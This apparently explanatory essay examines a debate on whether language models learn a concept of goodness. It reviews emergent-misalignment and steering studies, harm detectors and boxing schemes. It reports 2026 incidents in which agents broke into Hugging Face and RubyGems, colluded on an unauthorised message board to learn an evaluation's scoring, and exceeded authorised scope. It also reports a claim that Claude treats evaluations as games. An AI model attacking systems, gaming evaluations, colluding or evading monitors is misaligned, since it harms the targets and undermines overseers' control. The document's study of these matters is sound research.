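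Dalrymple predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will dissolve by 2032. Alfour listed developments he would count as progress, including reliable solutions to coordination problems, an agreed account of how to raise children well, and answers to lasting disputes that become common knowledge without mass persuasion by AI. These are useful tests, but a clever system could help with many of them without having any single concept of goodness.

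Alfour also explains what Dalrymple has noticed more directly, by saying that a language model can learn people's understanding of goodness more easily than goodness itself. A model that learned only people's understanding would sound wise to a wise questioner, just as the human simulator in the guarded-diamond example passes every test that people can check. Even if models have learned human morality, Alfour would not trust Claude, or a society of Claudes, with great power. He thinks that what people know about goodness lies mostly in how they have built their societies, and he would not trust a single person with such power either.

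A commenter on the debate proposed another rival explanation, that a model learns whichever moral outlook dominates its training and reports that outlook as the good. As an example, the commenter said that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes gave the view dominant in the language of the question, such as Russia's position on the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian. An easy test would be to ask a model about the same case in several languages. If it has one concept of goodness, its verdict should not change.

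### Thousands of hours of conversation

Dalrymple regained his confidence mainly by talking to models. He says question-and-answer benchmarks do not capture the concept at all, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. He compares models, and versions of the same model with different instructions, to see which explanation fits best.

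Alfour thinks such experience makes people worse judges. He says everyone adapts to what they spend time with by forming new associations, learning to enjoy fine distinctions, and starting to care what their companion would think. Models also adapt to their users. Someone who hopes to find wisdom will reinforce answers that sound wise to them. Those who find nothing of interest will stop looking, so the remaining experts will mostly be people who were impressed by the models. Alfour would give more weight to someone who had placed models in many real moral situations and recorded how often they acted well.

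Dalrymple accepts much of this. He says that if he had cared only about his own judgement, he would have stayed away from language models, and he wants some people to avoid them as a precaution. He twice reconsidered his position after a week's break from talking to models. In the comments he advised users to insist on honesty and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful because a person who objects to every deception they notice until they notice none may have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple answered that he still notices subtle deceptions every day, but believes he can perceive a more truthful tendency underneath.

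In the interview he also said that other people should not adopt his view just because he is convinced of it, since he cannot pass on the experience behind it. Everyone else therefore has to judge the theory by public evidence. That evidence has to support several separate claims, because a model may represent goodness internally without acting on it, and may act well in ordinary conversations without recognising an unfamiliar catastrophe.

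### Is there a direction for good and evil?

The best public evidence that the concept exists inside models comes from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained an aligned language model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Presenting the same code as material for a security course removed most of the effect, which suggests that the model had responded to the apparent intention behind the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

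This effect is called emergent misalignment. Dalrymple concludes from it that models have a natural internal direction running from good to evil. In his view, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour shifts all its behaviour towards evil, and training it on one kind of virtue should do the reverse. Alfour, who has trained many models, said he cared very little about this work.

Nadaf looked for such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized model, before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sport, and for each kept the four most important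 directions out of 5,120. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means that two sets span the same space. Random sets would overlap by about 0.0008.

After ordinary harmful training, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, which meant a second model rated them below 30 out of 100 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout training, the share was 0 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

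This is strong evidence that the misalignment in this model depends on something general that was already present. It is weaker evidence for a natural abstraction of goodness. The directions separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and either could be kind or evil. The model had also already been trained to behave as an assistant, so the directions may come from that training instead of from human writing as a whole. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Finally, this model's answers did not show the contrast that first suggested intention mattered. After training on the insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

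Nadaf did find a small difference at the first step of training. That step moved the model further towards misaligned answers when the code was insecure than when the same code was presented as educational, but only by about 7 per cent of the movement common to both. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat moved it further than the insecure code did, so most of what this measure detects is not ill will.

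Other studies also find overlap without showing that there is only one axis. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the main directions behind insecure code and toxic text in an aligned model. The most important direction for toxic text closely resembled the second most important one for insecure code. Because the model was aligned, the common factor could be a mechanism for suppressing unsafe output that developers deliberately trained into it.

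*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports differences that a single axis would not predict. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations. The paper therefore scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It calls the cause of the broad effect unresolved, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data. The model may infer what sort of author would write such text, as Dalrymple's account suggests, or training on a narrow task may happen to change parts of the network that also affect unrelated behaviour.

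### When a model has the concept and does not follow it

A commenter on the debate worried that a model may know what good means but not care. One experiment shows how far knowing and caring can separate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers found a direction for honesty in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an aligned model. They then trained a copy on risky financial data, which made it broadly misaligned, and used two methods to push the copy's activations along the original model's honesty direction.

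| Model | Misaligned answers (%) | Average alignment (0–100) | Honesty test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| After harmful training | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| After harmful training, first method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| After harmful training, second method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

Steering along the honesty direction still worked after harmful training, so the misaligned model had kept the representation but stopped acting on it reliably. This supports Dalrymple's distinction between learning a concept and following it. The results also count against the idea that all virtues change together, because the steered models did better than the original on the honesty test, yet more than a fifth of their answers were still misaligned.

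The behaviour of AI systems outside the laboratory in 2026 is less reassuring. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

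Willison (2026) drew attention to another case, reported by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx. They said that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes code, in May, and that nobody had disclosed the attack. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

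None of this shows that the models lack a concept of harm. Agents that break into a company to learn about a scoring system fit Dalrymple's complaint that rewards from automatic tests teach models to cheat. But his theory can explain almost any conduct, because it attributes good behavior to the learned concept and bad behavior to interference from training or instructions. He considers Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction and the later Fable 5 an improvement, but he offered his explanation after forming these impressions. A fairer test would be to compare models that differ only in how much of their reward comes from automatic tests, predict in advance how well each will behave relative to the others, and have independent observers record their conduct. Comparing o3 with Opus 4.5 is not such a test, because different companies built them with different data and methods.

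The interviewer raised a case of this kind from Andon Labs' business simulations, in which Claude used ruthless tactics while OpenAI's GPT models played fairly, even though many users consider Claude the best-aligned model. Dalrymple suggested that Anthropic tells Claude during some of its training that it is in an evaluation and that breaking things there is helpful, so Claude learns to treat evaluations as games in which the rules do not count. He admitted that he could not prove this. If he is right, Claude's good conduct depends on its ability to tell a test from reality. The commenter who worried about models that do not care also warned that outsiders can manipulate the cues models use to tell the two apart.

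Dalrymple proposes to handle unreliable conduct by having many AI systems check each other. If 20 systems work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of betraying the group, he says, a majority will never do so. This is right if the errors are independent, since the chance that at least 11 of the 20 defect on the same day is then about 2 in 10²⁸. But errors were not independent in the Hugging Face attack, where about 700 of 1,200 agents took part. If each had joined with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, one or two would have taken part. Dalrymple asks for diversity in instructions and underlying models, and for a council of between 5 and 31 centres of power. These measures would help against a fault in one company's training, but not if the systems can persuade each other or have all learned the same mistake from the same human texts.

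He gave the interview before the attack became public, so it contains no response to it.

### Recognising a catastrophe nobody has described

For the purpose of Dalrymple's original plan, the important question is whether a learned concept would flag a trajectory on which people die in some unfamiliar way. Suppose researchers want to read such a warning from a model's internal activity. The simplest detector takes the activity *h*, a list of numbers, and computes

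score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* make the score high on examples that people have labelled harmful and low on the rest. A score above a chosen threshold raises the alarm.

The detector may have learned to recognize harm, or only something that accompanied harm in the examples, such as violent language or an angry tone. A plan to close a flue to save energy contains neither, so a detector that relied on those cues could miss it. In the steering experiment, the honesty direction from the original model still worked in the misaligned copy, which gives some hope that directions survive changes to the model. The overlap of 0.51 that Nadaf found between subjects is also encouraging, although much remains particular to each subject. But both experiments concern familiar kinds of bad conduct, such as lying and dangerous advice, and do not test whether a detector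 would respond to a harm unlike any of its examples.

The task is harder because harmful plans are rare. Of the million plans for the building's heating, ten close the flue and kill the occupants. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 harmless plans and, on average, 9.9 harmful ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. If reviewers discard every flagged plan, the false alarms do little harm, because most plans remain, but a missed plan can still be chosen. If the harmful plans save the most energy and the detector misses each with an independent probability of 1 per cent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one gets through and the planner chooses it. If the detector misses them all for the same reason, the planner will choose one.

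Correcting a system until a detector stops responding can make the detector even less reliable, because it rewards both honest behaviour and deception that the detector misses. Researchers call this method "the most forbidden technique", and Alfour compared the advice to object to ever subtler deceptions with it.

People may also disagree about which outcomes the concept should flag. Dalrymple considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable and not necessarily bad, and he told Vals that keeping the future under recognisably human control is an "anti-goal". A model built on his idea of the good would therefore tend to rate as acceptable the gradual loss of control that all three formal measures can miss. It would flag that loss only if it predicted that the systems would later stop looking after people, which requires accurate prediction as well as good values. People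 who regard the loss of control as a catastrophe in itself would want a specification that forbids it, even if the most coherent account of goodness permits it.

The commenter was also concerned that a group of well-intentioned models can still do harm. The agents that seal the windows and light the heater could each have a sound concept of harm and still cause harm together if none of them sees the whole plan.

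### The learned concept and property *Q*

A learned concept and a formal property *Q* have almost opposite strengths.

| | Learned concept of good or harm | Formal property *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any situation that people can describe to the model, with unknown accuracy in unfamiliar ones | Every trajectory in the world model, but only harms that its variables can express |
| Readability | The model can give reasons in ordinary language, but they may not be what produced its verdict | Experts can read the definition, though a long list of conditions is hard to check for gaps |
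| Provability | A proof can establish what score the model gives, but not that the score is right | A verifier can prove that a policy satisfies *Q*, relative to the world model |

The great advantage of a learned concept is how many hazards it covers. A language model trained on thousands of safety manuals can flag a closed flue as dangerous even if the formal model omits carbon monoxide. Neither approach would catch a poison that no text describes.

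The learned score *s* could be turned into a safety feature, min(0, θ − *s*), where θ is the highest acceptable level of predicted harm. This fits the form in Dalrymple's hypothesis because it gives each trajectory a number of at most 0. But it moves the difficulty to P(*E* | *G*), the chance of existential safety when the features stay near 0. A verifier could at best prove that the network gives every permitted trajectory a low score, and a planner would then be searching for trajectories on which the network is wrong. People would also lose the protection of the readable definition that the hypothesis requires.

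A better use for the learned concept is to search for loopholes before deployment. Language models could examine proposed plans and raise objections in plain words, and reviewers could turn each valid objection into a variable in the world model and a rule in *Q*. Unfounded objections would take up some of the reviewers' time. If the models missed a danger, *Q* would be no weaker than before, as long as reviewers did not become less careful because the models had found nothing. This depends on models reporting dangers honestly, which Dalrymple says they do not always do.

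He still sees a need for proof, and told Alfour that nobody should use current models in critical systems without formal verification. He wants people to trust that models mean well, but not to trust them to avoid mistakes. In the interview he also described how to get useful work from a superintelligence that may be hostile. People keep it in a sealed environment and give it a problem in the language of the world model, such as designing a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. They add a ranked list of perhaps 50 further criteria, such as the smoothest possible surface, until only one answer is best. The system must prove that it has given that answer, which leaves it no freedom to hide a message or a flaw in the design.

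According to The Cognitive Revolution, he estimates that such problems could eventually account for 5 to 12 per cent of economic output. The method removes the system's freedom to choose among designs, but it does not add criteria missing from the specification. If the mask's specification omits the filter's toxicity, the single best answer may still poison the wearer.
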